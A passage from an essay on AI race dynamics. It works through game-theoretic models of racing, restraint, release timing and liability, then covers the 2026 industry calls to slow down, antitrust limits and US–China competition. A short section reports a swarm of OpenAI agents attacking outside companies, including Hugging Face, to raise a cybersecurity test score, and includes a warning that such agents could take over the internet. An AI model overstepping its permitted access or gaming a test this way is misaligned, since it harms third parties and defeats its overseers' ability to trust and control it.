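| Median | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of arrival within four years | Average number of years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 13% | 28 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 24% | 14 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 43% | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 75% | 2.4 |

The average wait is longer than the median because a constant chance allows for some very late arrivals.

"Within two decades" can imply quite different yearly chances of arrival. Even odds of arrival within 20 years imply a yearly chance of 3.4 per cent, while 90 per cent confidence implies 10.9 per cent, or a median of six years.

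In real forecasts, the annual chance that AGI arrives changes over time. The dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which assume that AGI arrives this century, imply a chance of about 2 per cent a year until 2039, 3.6 per cent from then until 2050 and 4.5 per cent over the following 15 years. A constant rate is a simplification, but it is good enough to show whether a nearer date strengthens or weakens the incentive to race.

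### Prize, danger and yearly income

Abraham and colleagues use a repeated version of RAND's game in which AGI has a probability p of not arriving in any given year, and so a probability 1 − p of arriving. When it arrives, the two countries receive the same payoffs as in the one-off game: the first to build it gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either hurried. Until then, they receive a yearly return from ordinary AI progress. This return is C for each country if both hold back, and F for a country that hurries alone.

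Suppose each country picks one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Its total is then the final payoff plus the yearly return multiplied by the average number of years without AGI, which is p/(1 − p). If its rival holds back, a country that hurries changes its final payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where x is the chance that a careful country still beats a hurried one. It also gains or loses F − C in every year of waiting. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

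((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The factor in front spreads the final gain over the years of waiting. It is about 1/28 for a median wait of 20 years and 1/2.4 for a median wait of two years.

F could be larger than C, because a hurried developer brings products to market sooner. It could also be smaller, if a crash programme costs more than it earns or if accidents drive customers away. Abraham and colleagues leave all these quantities as symbols. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

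In the first example, A − B = 100, x = 0.2 and c = 10. Hurrying alone improves the final payoff by 30 − 10 = 20, so restraint lasts only if it earns enough extra each year to offset that gain. In the second example, the danger is larger (c = 50), and hurrying alone lowers the final payoff by 20 but earns 1 more a year than restraint does.

| Median | Example 1: extra yearly income that restraint needs | Example 2: yearly value of avoiding the danger, against 1 from hurrying |
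|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.7 | 0.7, so restraint fails |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.4, so restraint holds |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 3.0, so restraint holds |
| 2 years | 8.3 | 8.3, so restraint holds |

A nearer date favours racing in the first example and restraint in the second. In the first, a modest commercial reward for caution is enough to keep both countries restrained when the median is 20 years, but the reward has to be almost twelve times as large when the median is two years. In the second, the danger at 20 years is so distant that the extra profit outweighs it, and restraint becomes stable only when the median falls below about 14 years.

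A nearer date gives the final outcome more weight relative to yearly income, and that outcome may favour either racing or a mutual pause. A nearer date therefore strengthens the case for racing for people who think the danger is small, and the case for a mutual pause for people who think it is large. This may partly explain why Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project drew opposite conclusions from similar dates.

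A long timeline also carries a risk, because when the danger is far off, states may hurry for ordinary commercial reasons without ever deciding to race to superintelligence. A state in the second example that could change its policy every year would hurry for as long as the yearly chance was below 4.8 per cent and then stop. On the panel's dates, it would still be hurrying in 2050. It might then struggle to slow down a programme that had run for decades and that many people's careers depended on.

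The model has no discounting, so a payoff in 20 years counts as much as one today. Adding a discount rate would not change the condition above, because it would shrink the value of both policies in the same proportion. The model also assumes that AGI will eventually arrive. If it might never arrive, each year without it is some evidence that it won't, and yearly income matters more. Abraham and colleagues point out that the yearly chance of AGI arriving may rise as knowledge accumulates.

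### Threats of retaliation

When two countries choose every year whether to hurry, each can also respond to what the other did the year before. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until either one hurries, and then both hurry forever. A country deciding whether to hurry first has to weigh one year's advantage against permanently losing its rival's restraint.

This calculation returns to the first example and assumes that yearly income is the same whatever the countries do. A country that hurries alone for a year gains 30 if AGI arrives in that year, which has probability h. But hurrying also starts a permanent race, which reduces its payoff by c whenever AGI arrives. The threat of a permanent race therefore deters hurrying if c is greater than 30h. The next table gives the smallest danger at which the threat works, for countries that don't discount the future and for countries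 that discount it by 5 per cent a year. In the one-off game, the danger had to exceed 30.

| Median | No discounting | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 8.8 | 9.8 |

With c = 10, the threat of retaliation keeps both countries restrained at all four dates, even though the one-off game with the same numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat also restores restraint at 20 years in the second example. But a nearer date always weakens the threat, because a country that cheats is more likely to win before the other can punish it. With no discounting and c = 10, the threat stops working once the yearly chance passes one in three, which corresponds to a median of about 1.7 years. Impatience also weakens the threat. A government that discounts the future by 30 per cent a year is slightly harder to deter with a 20-year median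 than a perfectly patient one is with a two-year median.

The threat of retaliation also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. In the round before that, they know their rival will defect next time whatever they do, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows the year in which superintelligence will arrive, so this argument doesn't apply directly, but a milder version does. Suppose both countries have c = 10 and expect the yearly chance of arrival to pass one in three in, say, 2035 and stay there. They then know that both will stop holding back that year, so neither has a reason to hold back in the years before it. In this respect, vague forecasts are better for cooperation than precise ones.

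Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing experiment did not know which round would be the last. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Players tended to answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices, which is consistent with retaliation but also with fear of falling behind.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a game in which reasoning backwards helps to limit a race. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every further advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. At some level of technology, the risk of going on alone outweighs the extra profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too, so neither firm goes past that level. Reasoning backwards restrains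 the firms because the game ends when going on becomes too dangerous, whereas in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting.

The result requires each firm to see immediately that the other has stopped. If detection is slow enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust has the same effect, because both firms keep racing if each thinks its rival may be the type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

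Repeated play makes the rivalry less stable in the models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). In the simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition increases the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root also adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The contrast with RAND's repeated game matters because a threat to retaliate does not deter an attacker whose first strike can remove the victim's ability to retaliate.

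### Whether effort moves the date or only the order

In RAND's repeated game, AGI is equally likely to arrive in a given year whether neither, one or both countries hurry. Hurrying only changes who is likely to be first. This is a strong assumption, because today's developers know many ways to turn money and chips into better models, and the shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows down.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, make the other assumption. In their model, a developer that follows safety precautions needs W rounds to reach "AI supremacy", and one that ignores them needs only W/s. If s is 1.5, ignoring precautions shortens a 30-round race to 20 rounds. The winner receives a prize B, and every round brings a smaller benefit b. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability r of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers copy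 whichever strategies earn the most per round.

When the race is short, the prize makes up nearly all of the payoff. Two careful players who share it get B/(2W) per round on average. Two reckless players finish sooner and get sB/(2W), but only with probability 1 − r. Both are better off being careful if r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent for s = 1.5. But careful play spreads through the population only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent, because a reckless player beats a careful one to the whole prize. When r is between 33 and 78 per cent, players race even though they would all be better off being careful. Below 33 per cent, they are all better off being reckless, and a rule that slowed them down would do harm.

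When the race is very long, the yearly benefits make up most of the payoff, and a setback mainly threatens those benefits. At a setback risk of 60 per cent, reckless players take over when the race is short and careful players take over when it is long. A nearer date favours racing, as in the first example above, but the mechanism differs because the risk here falls mostly on whoever takes it. Han and colleagues report that the results for short races do not change when the players share the risk.

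They conclude that it matters whether the date is early or late, but that the exact date isn't crucial. I don't think this helps much in choosing between a five-year and a 20-year forecast. Their short race has 100 rounds and their long one a million, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same two lengths. With their prize of 10,000 and yearly benefit of 4, the prize is worth 100 per round in the short race and 0.01 in the long one. The prize per round equals the yearly benefit when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. Whether five years and 20 years fall on the same side of that threshold depends on the size of the prize, which we can't work out from the date.

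If effort does move the date, a mutual race wastes money and also shortens the time researchers have to make the technology safer. Tan includes this effect in his model. The probability that AGI is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 37 per cent after ten years and 14 per cent after 20, so a race that brought the date forward from 20 years to ten would nearly triple it.

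Tan's "cancellation effect" depends on comparing leading with following at the same date. The danger cancels out because the technology is then equally unsafe whoever deploys it. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for future research. An agreement to wait ten years would change the danger, so the danger would not cancel out of a comparison between deploying now and deploying later.

If only the most advanced project determines when superintelligence arrives, a project that is behind cannot delay it by slowing down. A leader that stops can delay it by roughly the length of its lead, until the follower reaches the same point. The United States now leads by about half a year. Half a year of extra safety work may be valuable, but a delay of several years requires both sides to slow down.

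### Moving first to avoid being second

Competition can also bring a release forward when neither side speeds up its research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that improve their models at the same rate and choose only when to release. The first to release takes 70 per cent of the market. A firm with no competitor would wait 2.4 units of time for its model to improve, but a firm with a competitor is willing to release from 0.38 units onwards. From then on, 70 per cent of the market for a poor model is worth at least as much as 30 per cent for a good one later.

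Qi's preliminary paper concludes that both firms release at time 0.38. That can't be right, and it contradicts an earlier lemma in the paper. If both release then, they split the market equally, and either would earn about 40 per cent more by waiting until 2.4 and accepting the smaller share. On these numbers, one firm should release very early and the other should wait. With this correction, competition still brings the first release forward, but it doesn't make every firm rush.

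The incentive to release early depends heavily on the size of the first mover's advantage. If two firms would get equal shares whatever the order of release, neither would have any reason to rush. But if two governments each believe that the second to deploy superintelligence gets nothing, neither can choose to wait and go second, so both might deploy as soon as they can. Pre-emption is then most dangerous in the final months, when a system exists and its developers are deciding whether to test it for longer. A government can learn little about those months from a 20-year forecast, except that they probably won't come this year.

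### What a longer horizon allows

With a 20-year median, there is only a 13 per cent chance that AGI arrives during a given four-year presidential term. A president who cares mainly about the next election will give more weight to jobs and profits than to the final outcome, whether that outcome favours racing or restraint. Promises of restraint would also have to survive five presidential elections before the end of 2046. Qi gives a recent example of how fragile such promises are. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the next administration revoked it on its first day.

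More time makes an agreement easier to police. Suppose a reliable system for inspecting data centres takes five years to build. If the median arrival date for AGI is 20 years away, there is a 16 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the inspectors are ready. That chance rises to 50 per cent with a five-year median and 82 per cent with a two-year median. A government that expects AGI soon may therefore be less able to verify an agreement, even though it may want one more.

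The quality of inspection needed depends on the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when AI gets ahead of it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the other responds.

Take some illustrative yearly rates: development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and cuts its rival's by 10, safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and firms discount the future by 15 per cent. Their formulas then give the longest delay at which restraint can last:

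| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay in detecting a cheat |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint fails even with no delay |
| 6% | 2 years |
| 7.5% | 6 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

The model has no arrival date, and its firms care only about profits, so these figures don't apply directly to a treaty between states. They show that the need for verification depends sharply on the risk each side perceives. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies, which could begin before governments agree on anything.

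A longer horizon also makes today's lead less valuable. In RAND's repeated game, an extreme case, only the policies in the year of arrival affect who wins, so a country could hurry for 19 years, ease off in the 20th and have no advantage left. In Fudenberg and Koh's continuous-time model, by contrast, a lead lasts until its holder slows down. The record so far is somewhere in between, as American companies have stayed ahead but rivals have copied much of what they do.

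If copying and leaks halve a lead every two years, an extra year's lead gained today shrinks to six months by 2028 and to less than nine hours by 2046. On that assumption, sprinting now makes sense only for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Premises 2 and 4 therefore depend on each other, because extra effort today improves the chance of being first much more if the date is near. Power stations, chip factories and trained researchers keep their value longer than a software lead does, so a state with a 20-year forecast has more reason to invest in them than to cut safety tests.

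A government may have to act without knowing which forecast is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prioritise measures to avoid disaster however AI progresses, such as making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter hostile military uses of AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It would not remove a rival's reasons for hurrying, but it would reduce what the United States could lose by finishing second, which is one of the main reasons to hurry whatever the expected date.

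## Competition between AI developers

A company can profit from being first without dominating anyone. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes three reasons: early users supply data that improves the model, a company with a better in-house model can build the next one faster, and customers who have arranged their work around one company's AI find it expensive to switch. None of these advantages requires superintelligence. The obstacles that limit what a state can do with a lead, such as a rival's nuclear weapons, therefore don't weaken a company's reasons to hurry.

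Companies also bear less of the damage they might do, because a catastrophe caused by one company would mostly harm people who own none of its shares. Two governments can sign a treaty to go slowly, but two companies that agree to do so may be breaking the law.

### Why a crowded race is more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays the firm's AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

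When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose five evenly matched firms are racing to build AGI. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Even the winner expects 60 − 80 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on still faces the risk of catastrophe, and expects −80. If it stays, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects −68. Dropping out would be better for the firm only if it lowered the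 risk of catastrophe by more than six percentage points.

With these payoffs, winning stops being worthwhile once the risk passes one in three. The critical number of firms is the number that raises the risk to that level. Even with fewer firms, they may go faster than they would like, because none can easily slow down alone.

The critical number also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but it raises the risk when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many developers and increase it when there are few.

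A firm can sometimes slow the race by itself if it convinces its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more cautiously. The rivals then slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. The promise has to be believable, though, since every firm would like its rivals to think it is going slowly. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

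Choi and colleagues study when firms release a system they have already built. In their model, each of two firms can release its system immediately, or test it privately and decide in a second period. A release shows more reliably than private tests whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The two systems tend to be either both safe or both unsafe, because developers use similar methods. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

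Suppose that, before the second period, private tests would show whether the system is safe. Nobody then learns anything from an early release, and it costs the firm an average of 5 in liability for harm the system causes. If both firms release at the same time, each expects to earn 40 in the second period. If only one releases early, it expects 56 and the other 24. The table gives the total for the firm choosing the row, again with invented numbers.

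| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 24 |
| Release early | 51 | 35 |

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and each gets a payoff of 35 instead of the 40 it would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It is more likely when the first mover's advantage is large and when the two systems are similar. In some cases the game is a stag hunt instead, and firms release early only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute these cases to "fear of missing out".

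Two firms are instead too slow to release their systems when private tests are unreliable and the systems are very similar. One firm's release is then the best evidence about both systems, so each firm would rather let the other take the risk. Early releases are too rare, even if the only goal is to maximize the firms' combined earnings. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from a race to this kind of waiting, and finally to neither firm releasing early, which is by then the right choice for both.

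In the model, withdrawing an unsafe system stops the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that helps criminals write malware, but not for a system that humans can no longer control.

### When everyone shares the ruin

Tan's "cancellation effect", in which a shared danger does not affect any player's choice, applies to that worst case. Tan models two states but argues that the effect also holds with more players, including companies.

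Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the prize for deploying a safe AGI is 100, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the AGI is safe. A developer that deploys first expects a payoff of −130. If it lets its rival deploy an equally risky system, it expects −200, so it deploys. It would do so for any prize above 12.5. If the alternative were no AGI at all, it would want a prize of at least 262.5. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes between these two figures.

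A developer's confidence in its own safety work widens this range. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent, it would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing, because −210 is better than −250. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who worry most about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. He says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified racing in this way.

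### What liability, prize-sharing and mergers would change

In Tan's two-player model, closing the suicide region requires a penalty on the deployer equal to twice the loss from the catastrophe, because both players suffer that loss. The penalty is 2,000 in the example, and for a real catastrophe it would be more than any company could pay. Tan therefore recommends that developers deposit capital in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. He accepts that a company might still give up the deposit if it expected total dominance in return.

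Choi and colleagues argue that a firm's share of liability for harm should equal the share of the benefits it keeps. If a safe product would bring the firm 10 in profit and its customers 30 in benefits, the firm keeps a quarter of the value, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one. With full liability it would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm in return for a quarter of the benefit. This rule aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other.

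If the winner shares the prize instead, the loser in Tan's example would have to receive about 49 per cent of AGI's value for the winner to wait as long as is best for both. A smaller change is enough in the release game. If rules that made it easier to switch providers changed the split from 56–24 to 44–36, a firm would get 39 by releasing early and 40 by waiting, so both firms would wait. How much sharing is needed depends on the winner's initial share of the prize.

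Mergers have the most varied effects. A merger between the two firms in Choi and colleagues' model would end both the race and the waiting game, though the merged firm might still ignore harm to outsiders. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer firms develop AI more slowly and more safely, and consolidation improves welfare under some conditions. In Tan's model, merging two of five developers would leave the cancellation effect intact. The catastrophe would again affect a developer's choice only if a single developer remained, and that developer would hold enormous power.

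### The call to slow down

AI developers have described this kind of trap. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

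On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

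On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what more capable misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

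His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to how they could verify compliance.

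*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is about half a year, so by his reasoning democracies acting alone couldn't gain that much time unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

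Rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, mostly in a sentence or two. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of them set a date or a limit on the pace of development.

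The political response was less favourable. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

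### Antitrust law

One company could take up Sacks's dare more easily than several acting together. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks very much like one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. The earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing that would clearly be beneficial.

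An antitrust exemption would be hard to write. In Choi and colleagues' model, the firms avoid the race to the bottom if they maximise their joint profits. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from doing that, because they would usually do it by raising prices. An exemption would have to let companies agree on safety but not on prices, even though a delayed release can affect both. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

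Antitrust law can help explain why the companies have no shared limit on how fast they develop AI. It doesn't explain why any one company hasn't slowed down, because each is free to delay its own models or admit evaluators. It also doesn't prevent Congress from imposing the same limit on every company.

### What happened by December

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors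 can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but these commitments don't limit how fast it may advance.

Lawmakers have proposed stronger measures. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI.

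Anthropic made the most specific promise about speed. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. In late November, Amodei (2026) also reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the 14-day wait could become longer over time, and Anthropic has also pushed back its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this postponement as a delay in training.

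The 14-day wait slows Anthropic very little, since its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the company trains a frontier model every four months, and each one makes research 20 per cent faster than the last, two weeks with the older model would set it back by about 2.3 days, or 2 per cent of the four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. Even over the six further model generations he imagines, the waits would total only 12 weeks. The rule could still be useful as a test of whether outsiders can verify such a limit, and Amodei calls it an experiment and "a first small step".

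In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Later that month, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to racing drivers behind a safety car. That comparison looked out of date by November, when Artificial Analysis, an independent model tester, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and that Google DeepMind had released its fourth model in seven weeks. METR's autumn assessment also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

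Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Later that month, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, which gave it many new shareholders who expect growth.

Release dates are an imperfect measure, because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. If laboratories cut back their training in September, the effect might not show in releases until 2027. Progress could also have been faster without the call. But the public record to early December shows a few delays by individual companies and no sustained slowdown across the industry.

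### Whether the call served the companies that made it

From the start, critics were suspicious of Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Rules that require expensive audits can indeed protect large companies from small ones, and a slowdown would keep the leading company in first place. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

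Self-interest doesn't show that the warning is false. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a company may support common rules, even without public spirit, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In a model he developed with colleagues, a rule limiting the number of developers could make AGI safer while enriching those that remain.

Some of the evidence also fits poorly with a scheme to protect the leader. OpenAI endorsed the call although it was behind Anthropic, and Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he insists that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Those positions would expose Anthropic to extra costs.

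However, an insincere company could have issued the same statements endorsing a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a more difficult objection for Anthropic. Amodei says that leading the industry helps Anthropic raise its safety standards, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz considers the resulting standards too low to justify the extra speed. The critics are right that companies shouldn't write or enforce the rules alone, but this supports a government limit, with inspectors the companies don't choose, rather than continuing at full speed.

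### Which model fits best

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits these months best. Executives who warn of catastrophe, ask for common rules and keep investing are behaving like the firms in that model, each of which would prefer a slower race but can't easily slow down alone. The model's prediction about believable commitments has had only a weak test. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying an AI model. It is too soon to tell whether rivals will respond to the 14-day wait by slowing down.

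It is less clear that the industry has passed the critical number of firms, beyond which winning the race has negative expected value. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, he still expects AGI to be worth building and wants to build it more slowly. Outsiders who put the risk higher may think the industry passed that number long ago.

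Tan's model fits Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which resembles the saviour premium. Amodei denies, however, that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The model does badly in predicting that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face attack. One likely reason for the pause is that the attack threatened OpenAI's own reputation and business, and private losses, unlike shared ones, do not cancel out in the model. The pause did not last, so Tan may still be right over a longer period.

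Choi and colleagues' model is more useful for explaining the timing of particular releases. OpenAI had reason to spend longer on Astra if an unsafe release would have harmed it more than the weeks of delay. Amodei's advice that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it also makes sense if their systems share the same flaws. But there is little sign that developers are waiting for a rival to take the first risk. Google released four models in seven weeks, so premature release looks like the more pressing problem.

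## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Premise 6 is that rivals believe in the prize and act on that belief. American AI companies come close to doing this, since each keeps going partly for fear of the others. An arms race also requires states that do it, above all the United States and China. There is good evidence that the two countries compete in AI, but much less that either government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the evidence is weaker for China than for the United States. Many politicians in Washington nevertheless treat a race between the two countries as a fact.

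### What would count as evidence

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), distinguish a race to superintelligence from the aim of keeping a general technological lead over China. They thought most American politicians wanted only the general lead, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. A government that wants better drones, more chip factories and larger sales of AI products abroad has reasons enough to compete, even if it has never considered superintelligence. Good evidence of a race to superintelligence is therefore conduct that would be surprising in a government with only these ordinary aims. Five things are worth checking:

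- Stated goals: the government names AGI or superintelligence as its aim and wants to get there before its rival.
- Spending: it concentrates money, chips and researchers on that aim instead of spreading them across industries.
- Secrecy: it guards frontier research and restricts what researchers publish and where they travel.
- Export controls: it denies its rival chips and models, even when this costs its own companies a lot of money.
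- Reactions: it speeds up when it learns that its rival is getting closer.

Speeches are the weakest evidence of a race to superintelligence, because officials give up nothing by making them and often aim them at another audience. Giving up billions of dollars in chip sales is much stronger evidence, though a government might also do that to keep the chips out of ordinary weapons.

### American statements and American chip sales

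In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its measures are mostly about business. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, lists removing regulatory barriers, pressing states not to regulate AI, and speeding up infrastructure permits and government purchasing, especially purchasing by the Defense Department.

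Some officials behind this policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, said winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country can win that contest by selling more chips and software than its rival, but it has to do so every year.

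President Trump's own statements are less specific. In September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this line and also his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. He seems to believe that the winner will gain a lot, but he didn't say what, and he uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Democrats talk in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

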